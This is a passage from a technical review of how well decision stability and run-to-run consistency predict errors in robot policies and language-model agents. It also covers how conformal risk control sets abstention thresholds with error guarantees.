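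The proofs assume that the model has access to the exact value, but Davidov and colleagues had to estimate it in their experiments. They trained a small network to predict from the language model's internal activations whether the language model's final answer would be right. They tested two small models on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and compared their rule with other ways of abstaining.

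| Model | Accuracy on all problems | Accuracy at 10% coverage, their rule | Accuracy at 10% coverage, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 91% | 75% |

The estimates helped, but they came from training on examples of success and failure, not from a measure of stability. They were also far from a perfect ranking. Phi-3 could solve 16% of the problems, so a perfect ranking would have left no errors at 10% coverage, but more than a third of its answers at that coverage were wrong.

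## How well stability predicts success in experiments

The most direct test of a neighborhood probe would measure the stability of many of an agent's decisions, then compare how often the stable and unstable ones were wrong. The closest results are small. Elashkin and Grumberg measured five decisions in the Taxi environment, too few to estimate an error rate. Ahmed compared five ways of training a policy but did not score individual decisions.

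The larger experiments mostly study language models and robot policies trained to copy human demonstrations without any reward, so their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. A robot trained by imitation may behave erratically in an unfamiliar situation because no demonstration covered it. A reinforcement learning agent may have practiced in that situation and learned a bad response, so its errors could be more stable.

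### Successive moments in one run

When a robot replans before finishing its last plan, the two plans overlap. If it plans eight movements and carries out only four, the end of the first plan and the start of the second cover the same four moments. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, used this overlap in a failure detector called Sentinel. The robots had learned by imitation. The consistency score works as follows:

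1. Each time the robot plans, draw many possible plans from its policy.
2. Do the same the next time it plans.
3. Compare the two sets of plans over the moments that both cover, using a statistical distance between them.
4. Add this distance to a running total.
5. Raise an alarm if the total passes a threshold that 95% of successful trial runs stayed below.

Comparing sets of plans matters because a policy may have several good options. A robot that could pass an obstacle on either side might, by chance, sample a plan to go left and then a plan to go right. The two sets would still match if both contained the same mix of left and right. In a simulated pushing task, variation among plans at a single moment predicted failure poorly because successful runs also had varied plans.

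The running total picks up small inconsistencies that persist. It also grows with time, and a failed run can last longer because the robot never reaches its goal. Run length may therefore account for some of the detections.

Agia and colleagues divide failures into two types. In an erratic failure, the robot keeps changing its plan and may knock something over. In the other type, it acts consistently but makes no progress, for example by stalling, drifting away or putting an object in the wrong place. The consistency score isn't designed to detect this second type, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model, which can process both images and text, to assess from a video of the run whether the task is advancing.

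| Experiment | Main type of failure | Detected by the consistency score | Detected with the video monitor added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, simulated | Erratic | 99% | 100% |
| Pushing a chair, real robot | Not separated | 80% | 100% |
| Covering an object and closing a box, simulated | Consistent, without progress | 44% | 93% |

Box-closing appears in both simulated experiments, so the detection rate depends heavily on how the robot fails, even within one task. An operator who relied on consistency alone would have missed more than half of the failures in the last row. The chair experiment's percentages are rough because it had only ten failed and ten successful runs.

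Adding the video monitor also raised the share of successful runs that triggered a false alarm, from 6% to 13% in the first box-closing experiment. The monitor took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for a robot that has stalled but too slow for one about to hit something.

*ActProbe* tests how early in a run such signals appear. The robots are controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models also learned mainly from demonstrations. The detector uses a small network, trained on labeled successes and failures, to weigh and combine the disagreement between consecutive plans, the size of the planned movements, and the time elapsed.

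Over the first quarter of each run, this detector had an average AUROC of 0.76 across nine tests, ranging from 0.70 to 0.83. A simpler detector that only compared consecutive plans scored 0.62 to 0.78 in the seven tests where it applied. The simpler detector's range is the better estimate of how well stability alone predicts success, because the full detector also learned from examples of failure.

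The detectors performed much worse when the researchers moved them from simulation to a different, real robot without retraining them. In 24 trials of two picking tasks, the full detector was right 11 times and the plan comparison was right once. Random guessing would be right about 12 times.

The paper also applies the detector to reinforcement learning. While a robot policy practiced a task by trial and error, the detector ended attempts that seemed likely to fail. The policy reached the same final success rate with 2.9 times fewer interactions with its environment. The detector's imperfections matter less in this use, because a false alarm only wastes a practice attempt.

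### Small changes to the network

A tester can also keep the robot's situation fixed and slightly change the policy. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make four copies of a robot's network with small random changes to some of its weights. They measure how much the movements planned by the copies and the original differ for the same observation. The idea is that if the training data determine what to do in a situation, slightly different versions of the network should agree.

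This resembles El-Yaniv and Wiener's agreement among rules, but it uses only five rules, all closely related. If the original network learned something false, its copies probably contain the same mistake.

Lee and Har ran 6,000 simulated tests of a policy trained by imitation. They moved objects, changed the scenery or altered the objects' appearance. Disagreement among altered copies of the policy's network distinguished successful runs from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.866 across 12 groups of runs. Disagreement among several plans drawn from the original network averaged 0.814 and was the weaker predictor in every group.

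Results varied widely around the average, from 0.640 to 0.961, and both extremes came from groups in which the researchers had moved objects. In the group with the lowest result, the robot succeeded in 21% of runs, and disagreement among repeated plans scored 0.484, slightly worse than chance. A good result on one set of changes therefore doesn't ensure a good result on another set of the same kind.

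The method did detect some errors that look like fixed habits. In one run, the robot picked up a bowl and put it where the plate had been during training, although the plate had moved. The copies disagreed enough to trigger an alarm before the failure.

Lee and Har tested a real robot on a black cup after it had learned to pick up a green one. Disagreement among the copies had an AUROC of 0.862 over 50 runs. A detector that measured how unfamiliar the situation was scored higher, at 0.948, but the same kind of detector averaged only 0.736 in simulation.

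The size of the change to the network also affects how well stability predicts success. In a preliminary test with the green cup, small changes gave an AUROC of 0.75, while changes three times as large gave 0.40. Lee and Har chose the size using runs whose outcomes they already knew. A tester choosing the radius of a neighborhood probe faces much the same problem.

Unfamiliar situations may make a policy unstable, but the policy can still succeed in them. When Agia and colleagues changed the size of the box, their robot still succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors based on how different the scene looked raised an alarm on every success.

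In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) measure how unfamiliar a situation is to a policy using the policy network's internal representations. Their score is close to 0 when the network represents the situation similarly to one of the training demonstrations, and close to 1 when the representations are far apart. The score ranked tasks by failure rate about as well as disagreement between two separately trained policies did, and took as little as a fiftieth of the time to compute. Keller and colleagues caution that unfamiliarity does not imply failure.

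They raise a more general problem with this kind of experiment. On LIBERO-10, a standard set of ten simulated household tasks, a score does well on the usual tests mainly by identifying which tasks the training data covered poorly. Within a single task, chance affects the outcome so much that the tests barely measure whether the score can identify the dangerous situations. Each of Lee and Har's groups also pools ten tasks, so their AUROCs may partly reflect differences between tasks.

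### Changed contexts

For language models, the closest equivalent of a neighborhood probe is to add something irrelevant to a question and check whether the answer changes. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put a sentence on a similar topic before each question, such as one about tourists at an ancient castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The correct answer stays the same, which avoids the difficulty in Taxi, where a nearby state may require a different action.

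The study collected 30 answers to the original question and 30 to the question with added sentences, then scored how much the distribution of answers shifted. It compared this score with two simpler signals: agreement among repeated answers to the original question, and the model's stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC for each of the three, averaged over 16 models.

| Questions | Added context | Repetition | Stated confidence |
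|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.532 |
| Long factual texts | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| Programming | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.528 |
| Short factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.490 |
| Everyday knowledge | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.542 |
| High-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.496 |

Ten of the study's 26 models answered only the statistics questions. For every type of question, adding context predicted success better than repetition alone, by 0.015 to 0.079, so most of the signal was already present when a model answered the same question several times. Stated confidence was close to useless for predicting success.

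Stable errors may explain the weak result for statistics. Wu, Jiang and Aragam sorted the questions by how accurately and how stably the models answered them. In the statistics test, they found a sizable cluster of questions that models tended to get wrong consistently, which they attribute to shared misconceptions. A stability score ranks these wrong answers among the most trustworthy.

A high AUROC also doesn't mean that most stable answers are correct. On the short factual questions, the AUROC was 0.823, but the score's average precision in picking out correct answers was only 0.39 because the models usually answered wrong. That means an average of about 39% of the accepted answers were right as the threshold loosened to let in more of the correct ones.

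*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores a language model on a question together with a neighborhood of related facts. For a question about who held a particular office, the neighbors might be questions about the person's career. The score is how often the model gets the original question right, multiplied by the geometric mean of how often it gets each neighbor right. If it always answers the original correctly and gets two neighbors right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

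Computing this score requires knowing the right answers, so the neighbors are more like verified states than like the unlabeled states in a stability probe. The experiment also measures how well a model resists being misled, rather than how often it is correct. Xu and colleagues took facts that a model answered correctly every time, then tried to mislead it, for example by showing it other agents agreeing on a wrong answer. The table compares the 35% of facts with the lowest scores to the 35% with the highest.

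| Language model | Accuracy lost, low scores | Accuracy lost, high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo2 | 28.3% | 18.7% |

When models knew the related facts, they lost roughly a third to a half less accuracy under misleading context. Consistent answers across repeated attempts were, on their own, a poor predictor of this robustness. In a preliminary test, one model answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 attempts, but misleading context cut its accuracy on them to 33.8%. However, these contexts contain false evidence, so some changed answers may reflect reasonable trust in other sources.

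Xu and colleagues also trained a model to keep its answers the same across contexts. On 100 newly learned facts, its average accuracy under misleading contexts was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. They warn that people could use the same technique to entrench false information. A model trained this way might give stable answers whether or not they were true, so stability would be weaker evidence that they were correct.

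### Repeated runs

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* has the most detailed data on repeated runs. Four language-model agents each answered 200 questions ten times. The questions required combining facts from several passages, and the agents could search for a passage, read it or give an answer. The table gives each model's results on consistent tasks (at most two different action sequences in ten runs) and inconsistent ones (at least four).

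| Model | Accuracy, consistent tasks | Accuracy, inconsistent tasks | AUROC for detecting errors | Consistent-wrong, share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 | 9.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 | 5.5% |

The AUROCs are probably a little too high, because the paper reports whichever consistency measure worked best for each model. That measure was the number of different action sequences for Gemini and how widely the final answers varied for the others. In a separate comparison of three of the models on 100 questions, the AUROCs were 0.65–0.74 for consistency and 0.48–0.55 for the models' stated confidence.

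The paper also tests abstention. Each agent attempts a task three times and answers only if all three answers agree:

| Model | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy when three runs agree | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Comparing answers across runs gave Gemini almost no gain, even though its action sequences were the best predictor of errors in the study. Evidently its runs could take different routes to the same wrong answer. So whether consistency looks useful for Gemini depends on whether the tester compares actions or answers.

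Taking a majority vote among three runs, instead of abstaining when they disagreed, raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. According to the paper, an early mistake, such as searching for the wrong person, can commit an agent to a wrong course, and the agent tends to repeat that mistake across runs.

The agents' early behavior was much less informative than their final answers. Agreement among runs on the second action predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.49–0.60, so it would give an operator little early warning.

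A tester can also change how consistent an agent appears by adjusting its temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in a language model's choice of words. In a small test with 20 questions, setting the temperature to zero made Claude and Gemini follow a single sequence of actions on every task. Accuracy stayed the same as at the normal setting, at 85% for Claude and 75% for Gemini, so the perfect consistency was a result of removing the randomness and not evidence that the agents were reliable.

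Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, studied language-model agents that use tools such as a calendar, a contact list and email. Six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each, for 1,140 runs. The tools always gave the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. Yagubyan measured two things:

- Whether the agent called the same tools in the same order. The average similarity was 0.87, where 1 means identical sequences.
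- Whether it gave the tools the same inputs, such as search terms, dates and message text. The average was 0.69.

When tool sequences were highly similar, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when they were less similar. The consistency of the inputs had no statistically significant relationship with success. Many input differences were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitalization. A tester who counts every difference between two actions as instability may therefore obscure the differences in tool sequences that are related to success.

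The correlation between tool-sequence similarity and correctness was 0.32, so similarity accounted for about 10% of the variation in correctness. Even in the high-similarity group, almost one run in ten was wrong.

Banerjee and Raichura show that consistency can be a poor predictor of a whole system's success. Their largest Llama agent scored only 0.07 for consistency across tasks and solved 26% of them, while GPT-4o scored 0.81 and solved 25%, though over only 116 runs.

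### How much of the link is difficulty

Because easy tasks favor both consistency and correctness, difficulty alone can create a large gap in accuracy between consistent and inconsistent tasks. Suppose an agent is right on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, whether or not it behaves consistently:

| | Consistent tasks | Of these, correct | Inconsistent tasks | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
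| 100 easy tasks | 90 | 81 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 hard tasks | 30 | 12 | 70 | 28 |
| All 200 tasks | 120 | 93 (78%) | 80 | 37 (46%) |

The overall gap is more than 30 percentage points, even though consistency makes no difference within either group. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* checks for this by grouping the questions by how often the four models got them right. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was on consistent tasks than on inconsistent ones.

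| Model | All 200 questions | 132 easy | 32 medium | 36 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +45.3 | +16.5 | +34.3 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5 | +32.8 | +6.8 | +15.0 | +8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +26.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 | −5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +17.6 | +11.2 | +6.7 | −5.6 |

Most of the gap disappears on the easy questions for every model except Llama. The medium and hard groups are small, and the negative values on hard questions come partly from strict scoring. For example, "Kelly Osbourne" was marked wrong because the expected answer was "Kelly Lee Osbourne". With more lenient scoring, all four gaps on the hard questions are positive, between 9 and 16 points.

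The paper also adjusts for difficulty as a continuous quantity. After this adjustment, the correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy is −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. A correlation of −0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in accuracy. The adjustment may go too far, since each model's own results helped determine which questions counted as difficult. Claude also made few errors on easy questions, so there was little for any score to detect.

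The same concern applies to Yagubyan's results, because agents were less consistent on deliberately vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, than on clearly specified ones. The 90.2% and 61.2% figures pool both kinds of task, so some of the gap between them may reflect how clear the requests were.

A score that only tracks task difficulty is still useful for deciding when to call a person if the agent receives a mix of easy and hard tasks and nobody knows which are which. It adds much less when the tasks are all of one kind or the operator can already tell which are hard. The adjusted results are more relevant for judging a particular decision whose difficulty is already apparent.

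### The errors that stay stable

Difficulty doesn't always make an agent inconsistent. One person reviewed the 52 consistent but wrong results on the hard questions in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* and judged about 70% to be real errors. Banerjee and Raichura found something similar in software engineering, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 on their similarity scale for the easiest third of tasks and 0.80 for a group of tasks that no agent had solved in any recorded run.

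Consistent-wrong tasks made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors but only 25% of Llama's. Claude was the most accurate and most consistent of the four models. One possible reason is that erratic errors disappear first as agents improve, leaving a larger share that consistency can't detect. Four models are too few to establish this trend, though. Wu, Jiang and Aragam also found that in two families of language models, stability generally tracked correctness more closely in the larger models.

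The practical effect of these errors becomes clearer in numbers. Applied to 1,000 tasks, the rates for answering only when three runs agree give approximately these results:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when answering everything once | 185 | 278 |
| Abstentions | 382 | 353 |
| Errors that remain | 75 | 172 |
| Errors avoided | 110 | 106 |
| Errors avoided by the same number of random abstentions | 71 | 98 |

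If an error costs $100 and an abstention costs $20, Claude's 382 abstentions cost $7,640 and prevent about $11,000 in errors, not counting the cost of the extra runs. About 270 of the withheld answers were correct. For Gemini, abstaining at random would have avoided almost as many errors as abstaining unless three runs agreed.

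## Setting the threshold with conformal risk control

The error rates in these experiments don't guarantee anything about the next decision. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses labeled decisions to set the threshold, keeping the expected loss on a new decision at or below a chosen limit, α.

With a stability score, the procedure works as follows:

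1. Fix the policy and the way of measuring stability.
2. Collect *n* decisions of the kind the agent will face, and label each one right or wrong. These are the calibration decisions.
3. Score the stability of each decision.
4. For every possible threshold λ, give a decision a loss of 1 if the agent would act on it and be wrong. Correct decisions and abstentions have a loss of 0.
5. Choose the most permissive threshold that satisfies

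(*L*₁(λ) + … + *L*ₙ(λ) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Adding the extra 1 to the numerator counts the next decision as an error in advance. With 199 calibration decisions and a 5% target, the numerator can be at most 10, so the agent can have at most 9 accepted errors, meaning wrong decisions it would have acted on. With fewer than 19 calibration decisions, the extra 1 alone puts the fraction above 5%, so the agent has to abstain every time. A 1% target requires at least 99 calibration decisions.

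The guarantee assumes monotonicity and exchangeability. Monotonicity means that a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any decision, which holds here because a stricter threshold can turn an accepted error into an abstention but can't create an error. Exchangeability means that the calibration decisions and the new one could be reordered without changing their joint probability, as with independent draws from one source.

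To see why the procedure works, suppose the operator also knew the new decision's label. The operator could then choose the most permissive threshold with at most 10 accepted errors among all 200 decisions. The new decision is equally likely to be any of the 200, so its chance of being an accepted error is at most 10 in 200, or 5%. In practice the operator doesn't know the label, so the procedure counts the new decision as an accepted error, which makes the threshold at least as strict. By monotonicity, the expected loss is no higher.

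This 5% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new decisions. If the agent's overall error rate is well above 5%, the true rate of accepted errors varies between calibration sets of 199 with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Slightly under half of these sets would then give a threshold at which the true rate exceeds 5%.

### Two error rates

The procedure limits the joint probability that the agent acts and is wrong. Selective risk, the error rate among the decisions it acts on, is higher. Suppose the threshold in the example accepts 60% of the 199 decisions, or about 119. Nine errors are 4.5% of all the decisions but about 7.5% of the accepted ones. In general, the limit on selective risk is the joint limit divided by coverage. A joint limit of 5% allows a selective risk of up to 8.3% at 60% coverage and 50% at 10% coverage.

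The basic procedure can't control error given action because that rate isn't monotone. In the earlier risk-coverage example, one score's error rate rose from 17% at 60% coverage to 50% at the stricter 20%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to such cases. An accepted error still has a loss of 1 and an accepted correct decision a loss of 0, but an abstention now has a loss of α. The average loss is then at most α exactly when the error rate among accepted decisions is at most α. At 60% coverage in the example, this allows 5 accepted errors instead of 9.

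The extension needs a correction for how much the threshold depends on single calibration cases. Let *K* be the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranked list when one case is left out. For targets α below 50%, Angelopoulos proves that the expected loss exceeds α by at most 2(1 − α) × (average *K*) / (*n* + 1). With *n* = 199 cases and a 5% target, this bound is about 1 percentage point if *K* averages 1, and 9.5 points if it averages 10. Dividing the excess by coverage gives the excess in error given action.

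*K* tends to be small if the score ranks decisions well. It can be large if the error rate among accepted decisions stays close to the target over a long stretch of the ranking. In a test with 1,000 calibration photographs and a target of 90% accuracy, the estimated correction was 0.6 points, which raised accuracy from just below 90% to just above it. The estimate came from resampling the calibration data, and no one has yet proved that such estimates are reliable.

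The same test included Learn-then-Test, an older method that controls error given action with a chosen probability (90% in this test) over the draw of the calibration set. This also protects an operator against an unlucky calibration set, but it lowers coverage. Learn-then-Test was the most conservative method in the comparison.

Another possible repair is to force the loss to be monotone. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two ways. One replaces each decision's loss with the highest loss it has at the current threshold or any stricter one. For error given action, this would stop the agent from ever acting. Every correct decision would have a loss of α, because the agent abstains on it at some stricter threshold, so the corrected average would always exceed α. The other applies the same step to the average loss, which avoids this problem, but its general guarantee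 holds only as the calibration set grows without limit.

### The guarantee holds for any score

Nothing in the proof depends on what the score measures. Suppose an agent gets 40 of the 199 calibration decisions wrong, and compare four scores under the basic procedure with a 5% target:

| How the score ranks decisions | Accepted | Coverage | Error rate when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every correct decision above every error | 168 | 84% | 5.4% |
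| Fairly well, as in the example | 119 | 60% | 7.5% |
| At random | About 48 | 24% | 19% |
| Every error above every correct decision | 9 | 4.5% | 100% |

All four scores satisfy the guarantee because each leads to nine accepted errors. With the random score, the agent has about the same error rate when it acts as it would without a threshold, and it meets the limit only by abstaining on three quarters of its decisions. With the last score, the agent acts only when it is wrong. Consistent-wrong decisions make a stability score more like the last one because they rank among the most stable.

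A valid guarantee is therefore not evidence that stability predicts correctness. Coverage is more informative. A stability score isn't helping if its coverage is no higher than the 24% a random score would achieve.

Controlling the error rate among accepted decisions is more demanding. With a random score, about 20% of accepted decisions are wrong at any threshold, so a method that limits this rate to 5% has to abstain almost always.

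### A test on simulated robots

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) applies the basic procedure to simulated robots that pick up and place objects. The robot's policy proposes a movement, the system makes eight noisy versions of it, and a scorer picks the best. Without abstention, the robot carries out that choice even if all eight are unsafe.

A movement is labeled unsafe mainly if its contact force exceeds a limit. With a single limit of 50 newtons, 45% of movements were labeled unsafe, but so were 92% of expert demonstrations with a pack of butter. Singh and colleagues then set a limit for each task from its demonstrations, and the share of movements labeled unsafe fell to 8.6%. The choice of force limit matters as much as the threshold, because the guarantee applies to errors as the labels define them.

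They compared three scores. For each one, they repeatedly split 250 decisions at random into training, calibration and test sets, with 75 for calibration. The table gives the absolute value of the correlations and the share of splits in which at most 5% of the executed movements in the test set were unsafe.

| Score | Correlation with unsafe movements | Correlation with the amount of noise added | Splits within 5% |
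|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the eight versions | 0.01 | 0.98 | 12% |
| The policy's own confidence | 0.05 | 0.98 | 15% |
| A network trained to predict unsafe movements | 0.38 | 0.14 | 86% |

The disagreement score comes closest to a stability probe, but it measured almost only the noise that the system had added. When the variation came from the policy's own randomness instead, the correlation between disagreement and unsafe movements rose to 0.20. The trained network did better, but it learned from labeled examples of unsafe movements and used camera images and the task's identity.

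In a larger data set, the trained score with a conformal threshold cut the share of executed movements that were unsafe from 8.6% to 3.1% at 80% coverage. An ordinary threshold, tuned on separate data without any guarantee, cut it to 3.4% at 79% coverage. The main benefit of the conformal threshold was consistency across data splits. Its highest unsafe share on any split was about 6%, compared with 14% for the ordinary threshold.

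Singh and colleagues state a theorem that if the robot acts, the chance of an unsafe movement is at most the target, but their proof doesn't support it. The procedure counts movements that are both executed and unsafe, then divides by all the calibration decisions, including abstentions. The standard argument therefore limits the share of all decisions that lead to an unsafe movement, but the last step of the proof treats this as a limit on the share of executed movements that are unsafe. In the smaller data set, the robot acts on 78% of decisions, so a 5% limit across all decisions allows up to 6.4% of executed movements to be unsafe.

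The results for disagreement are also evidence against the theorem, which should hold for any score. If 8.6% of movements were unsafe and the score were unrelated to safety, the robot could execute 58% of movements and keep those that were both executed and unsafe within 5% of the total, but 8.6% of the executed movements would still be unsafe. That would explain why disagreement kept the unsafe share of executed movements within the limit in so few splits. The trained score did achieve a low rate in the experiments, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

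### Certifying a whole policy

An operator may want to know whether to use a policy at all. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, address this for industrial processes, where a conventional controller can take over if the learned policy isn't good enough. Here each calibration case is a complete policy:

1. The operator specifies the expected operating conditions, such as 70% normal and 30% stressful. A policy is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of scenarios drawn from them.
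2. A search in simulation looks for conditions near the border between success and failure.
3. A network uses the results to predict how likely the policy is to be unsafe.
4. The method compares these predictions with the labels of 500 other policies and computes a margin large enough to cover the underestimate in about 90% of cases.
5. It deploys the policy if the prediction plus the margin is at most 5%, rejects it if the prediction alone is above 5%, and otherwise abstains.

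Jang and colleagues prove that the joint probability that a new policy is unsafe and gets deployed is at most 10%. They assume that the new policy is exchangeable with the calibration policies, that the labels come from scenarios the search didn't use, that the network learned from other policies, and that the failure threshold is below 50%.

A team that trains many policies and submits the most promising one breaks the exchangeability assumption. The 500 policies in the experiments came from 18 combinations of training settings and 28 random seeds. Jang and colleagues call this a practical approximation to an exchangeable pool.

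The margin is zero if no more than 49 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe, because safe policies have an underestimate of zero by definition and the margin is the 451st smallest underestimate. The 10% guarantee then holds because unsafe policies are rare, and deploying every policy would also satisfy it.

In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the deployed policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The proof doesn't limit the share of deployed policies that are unsafe. The method reached a definite decision, including rejections, for 88.6% of policies.

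When operating conditions differed from the specification by 10%, 7.2% of deployed policies were unsafe. When they differed by 30%, 19.4% were unsafe, or 9.2% if the operator kept recalibrating.

### Limiting how far a policy changes

An operator who already has a safe policy can control risk without a stability score or abstention. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy π₀ and a new policy π that promises higher reward but may be unsafe. They mix the two by capping how much more likely the new policy can make any action:

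capped policy ∝ min(π, β × π₀)

A low β stays close to the safe policy, and a high β allows the new one to act freely. Suppose the safe policy takes a bold action 10% of the time and a cautious one 90% of the time, while the new policy is bold 80% of the time. If the bold action causes harm in 12% of cases and the cautious one in 2%, the cap has these effects:

| Cap β | Chance of the bold action | Chance of harm |
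|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 10% | 3% |
| 0.86 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 7% |
| 8 or more | 80% | 10% |

With a 5% limit, the best cap is about 0.86. The chances of harm are unknown, so the agent estimates them from the safe policy's records. At this cap, the bold action is three times as likely as under the safe policy, so each record of it gets three times the weight. The method starts with a low cap and raises it as long as the weighted average loss, plus a worst-case allowance for the next action, stays within the limit.

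Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, *B* − α) × ε

*B* is the largest possible loss, and ε measures the relative change in the cap when one calibration case replaces another. With *B* = 1, α = 5% and ε = 1%, the limit is just under 6%. The proof uses exact weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

In a synthetic problem modeled on the design of biological molecules, more than 80% of the new policy's proposals were soon infeasible without a cap. The cap kept this share near the chosen limit. Limits somewhat above 60% also led to slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the system wasted fewer trials. The method requires knowing how likely each policy is to take each action, and the situations the agent meets must not change.

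*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) studies single decisions about whether to treat someone. A treatment is harmful if the person would have done better without it. For each new person, the method computes a p-value, which is small when the evidence against harm is strong. It recommends treatment only if the p-value is at most α.

Even past cases have no label for harm because, as in Sawarni and colleagues' data, the outcome under the other option is missing. Jin and Egami replace the missing label with one computed from the observed outcome. In a randomized experiment, the guarantee holds for any sample size, even if the model of outcomes is wrong. If the data come from ordinary practice, they have to estimate who tends to get treatment, and the guarantee holds only approximately.

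This guarantee limits the chance that the method treats someone *and* harms them. With a 5% limit and 1,000 new people, it allows an expected 50 people to be harmed. If the method treats only 100 of them, half of those it treats could be worse off. Jin and Egami point out that treating people at random with probability α, the limit, would also satisfy the guarantee. Like the random score above, this is safe only because it rarely acts. They aim to do as much good as possible within the limit, and they prove that their method approaches the best achievable result when its models are accurate.

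### Decisions in sequence

Decisions within an episode affect one another, which can break the assumptions behind all these guarantees. If 199 calibration decisions come from ten taxi trips, one trip that goes wrong early can produce many errors, so the 199 decisions contain much less information than 199 independent ones would.

The cleanest solution is to calibrate on whole episodes, as Agia and colleagues did for Sentinel's alarm threshold. The operator collects 199 episodes and assigns a loss of 1 to any episode with an accepted error. This takes far more data, and the same percentage limit is much stricter when applied to episodes than to decisions. With 200 independent decisions in each episode, keeping accepted errors to 5% of episodes requires an accepted-error rate of about 0.026% per decision.

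Labeling one randomly chosen decision from each episode takes less work. The cases are then exchangeable again, but the guarantee covers only a randomly chosen decision from a new episode and doesn't limit how many errors that episode contains.

Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, predict a range for an agent's total reward. They sample recorded steps at random so that consecutive steps rarely appear together. In small simulated tasks, the range contained the true total close to the intended 90% of the time. Their guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data, and it weakens if the estimated weights or the learned model of rewards are inaccurate.

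#### When the policy or the threshold changes

A changed policy visits different states, so calibration decisions from the old policy no longer represent those the new one will face. Reweighting can correct for this by giving more weight to episodes that the new policy is more likely to produce. Each episode's weight is the product, over all its steps, of the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's. This product can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, a problem Gan and colleagues describe as a curse of horizon. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each recorded action, an episode of ten steps has a weight of 1,024. A ratio of 1.1 per step gives a weight of about 190 million after 200 steps, so a single episode can outweigh all the others.

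Conformal policy control limits the ratio for each action, but a limit of 1.1 per step still allows this product. It also assumes that the situations the agent faces don't change, which is false if the agent's actions determine its next state. An operator could treat each episode as one action and cap its ratio, but if episodes are long, this would keep the agent very close to the safe policy.

The environment can also drift while the policy stays the same. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, 2024) weights calibration cases by their relevance to the new case, for instance by favoring recent ones. The method depends on well-chosen weights, and concentrating them on a few cases leaves less usable data.

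Abstaining also changes which states the agent reaches. Suppose a taxi abstains near a wall, and a person takes over and drives it to a part of the grid where its policy is worse. A stricter threshold can then lead to *more* accepted errors, so monotonicity fails along with exchangeability. To handle this, the operator can run the agent and its backup together at each candidate threshold and choose one with a method that doesn't need monotonicity, such as Learn-then-Test. Testing ten thresholds on 199 episodes each takes 1,990 episodes.

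#### Adjusting the threshold during use

Online methods keep adjusting the threshold as feedback arrives and don't assume exchangeability. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents one for language models that answer questions. At each step, the system picks one of 1,000 thresholds at random, favoring those that have worked well. If it answers, a user marks the answer right or wrong.

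One response gives information about many thresholds. If the user marks an answer wrong, every threshold that would have allowed it receives the same loss. If the system abstains, it would also have abstained under every stricter threshold. Lee and colleagues prove that the error rate among answered questions approaches the target or falls below it, provided the system doesn't abstain almost always. Any excess over the target shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of questions. The result holds even if an adversary chooses each question after seeing how the system handled the earlier ones.

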